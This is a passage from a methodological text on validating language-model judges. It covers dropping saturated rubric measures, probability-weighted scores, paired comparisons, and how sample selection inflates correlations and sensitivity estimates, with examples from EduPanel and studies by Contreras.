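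Some researchers drop saturated dimensions. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) started with 24 measures of teaching quality for videos. Its judge gave nearly all the videos in a pilot set top scores on several measures, and the main study kept only 10 measures, which saved raters' time. The pilot set was separate from the 12 videos in the main study.

But the pilot videos were all of high quality, so the top scores may have been correct, and the same measures might have separated good videos from poor ones. Or people might have seen differences that the judge missed, in which case dropping those measures would hide the judge's failures and make the judge look more accurate than it would be on the full rubric. Choosing measures by how much the judge's scores vary also favours those where the variation is only noise. It would be fairer to include weak videos in the pilot and have people rate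 the videos on all 24 measures before dropping any.

More varied scores aren't necessarily more accurate. EduPanel, which divides the work between three agents, produced scores with a standard deviation of 1.44, compared with 1.22 for the reference scores. A version that did everything in a single call had a standard deviation of only 0.77, but both versions had a mean absolute error of 0.55 points. When Dong and colleagues removed the video and left only the transcript, the scores bunched near the middle of the scale and their correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.84 to 0.23. Scores that bunch in the middle can therefore mean that the judge has too little evidence.

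### Finer scales, answer probabilities and paired comparisons

If the judge detects a difference but its scale is too coarse to record it, a finer scale may help. Suppose one interpretation describes a lesson on fractions, and another says that the girls "naturally" prefer tidy work. A yes-or-no judge might answer "no" to both, while a judge with a 1-to-5 scale might give them a 1 and a 2.

If the outputs are equally harmless, however, a finer scale only gives the judge more ways to score them differently. To test whether the differences in scores are real, a team can score every output twice. Differences that don't repeat are noise, and even those that do may reflect something irrelevant, such as length, so people need to check a sample. Judges also don't always use a finer scale. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which a judge gave tied whole-number scores even when the prompt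 requested decimals. They suggest coarser scales as a partial remedy for clustering.

Answer probabilities can provide finer scores without changing the scale. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer before it produces one. The evaluator can average the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities:

expected score = Σ k × P(k)

Here k is a possible score and P(k) is its probability. If "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, an output with a 1% probability of "yes" would have an expected score of 0.01, and one with a 30% probability would have an expected score of 0.30, even though the judge would most likely answer "no" to both.

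Many models don't reveal these probabilities, but running the judge repeatedly and averaging its answers gives a similar result. Contreras had models answer each item of his questionnaire 30 times, and for the seven models that reveal probabilities, the averages correlated at 0.999 with the probability-weighted scores. But those answers were spread over a 5-point scale, and repetition is much less efficient when scores are near the floor. If the probability of "yes" is 1%, the chance of seeing even one "yes" in 30 runs is only 26%.

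Repetition may still be better for judges that write an explanation first, as Bedrock's do. The explanation may largely settle the answer, so the answer probabilities after it would be close to 0 or 1. Repeating the whole process can produce a different explanation.

Very small probabilities can also recreate the original problem. If one model's average probability of "yes" is 0.01% and another's is 0.03%, Spearman's ρ ranks them just as it would if the gap were large, even if the gap comes only from sentence length. The evaluator still has to test whether differences this small repeat and match human judgments.

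In a paired comparison, the judge chooses the better of two outputs. Gautam and colleagues note that these comparisons are usually more reliable than absolute scores, which can shift between judges and runs. They could help with the school activities, where two plans might both deserve a 3 but one might still involve students more.

Paired comparisons add noise when the two outputs don't differ on the quality being judged. If neither interpretation contains a stereotype, a judge that has to pick one may choose at random, prefer the first, or favour the more fluent. It should therefore be allowed to call a tie and be shown each pair in both orders. The number of comparisons can also be large, since 712 outputs form 253,116 pairs. A comparison also can't show how harmful either output is, because the better of the two may still be unacceptable.

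### Do the results apply to ordinary outputs?

Including damaged or unusually varied material tends to raise correlations, and the higher correlations may not hold for the outputs a judge scores in practice. In the voice-agent study, just over a quarter of the recordings had planted defects. Without them, the correlation between raters' audio clarity scores almost vanished. Reporting only the correlation for all 209 recordings would therefore be misleading about how well the raters could rank normal calls. Cohen's kappa also depends on how common the problem is, so the 0.79 in *Redirected, Not Removed* doesn't predict the kappa for teacher interviews.

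A correlation measured on a sample with added harmful outputs is not a valid estimate for ordinary use. But ordinary outputs can't show whether a judge recognises harm if almost none of them are harmful. A study therefore needs both kinds of output and should report the results separately, using the harmful outputs to measure sensitivity and the ordinary ones to measure specificity. Sensitivity may still be lower in practice if natural stereotypes are subtler than the planted ones.

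How researchers choose a sample affects how much it inflates a correlation. Contreras used the judges' scores to help select 300 of 2,500 outputs for human rating. He divided the outputs into thirds by score and sampled from each, while also balancing model families and traits. Sampling equally from each third keeps the spread of scores about the same as in the full set, because each third contains the same number of outputs. Taking only the top and bottom tenths would instead raise a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.49 if the data were normally distributed.

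Sampling by tertile can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose most of one model's outputs are in the highest third. If researchers take equal numbers from each third for every model, they will include too few of that model's high-scoring outputs, and its average human rating will move closer to the other models' averages. The correlation between model averages, which was 0.51 in Contreras's study, could then be too low.

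A saturated score can't be divided into useful thirds, because almost all the outputs are tied. The alternative is to sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately and weight the results. Suppose people read all eight outputs flagged for Stereotyping in the interview study and 300 of the 3,552 unflagged ones. If they confirmed six of the flags and found three stereotypes among the 300, the estimated total would be:

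6 + 3 × 3,552 / 300 = 41.5

The judge's sensitivity would then be about 6/41.5, or 14%. Without the weighting, the judge would appear to have caught six of nine stereotypes, or 67%.
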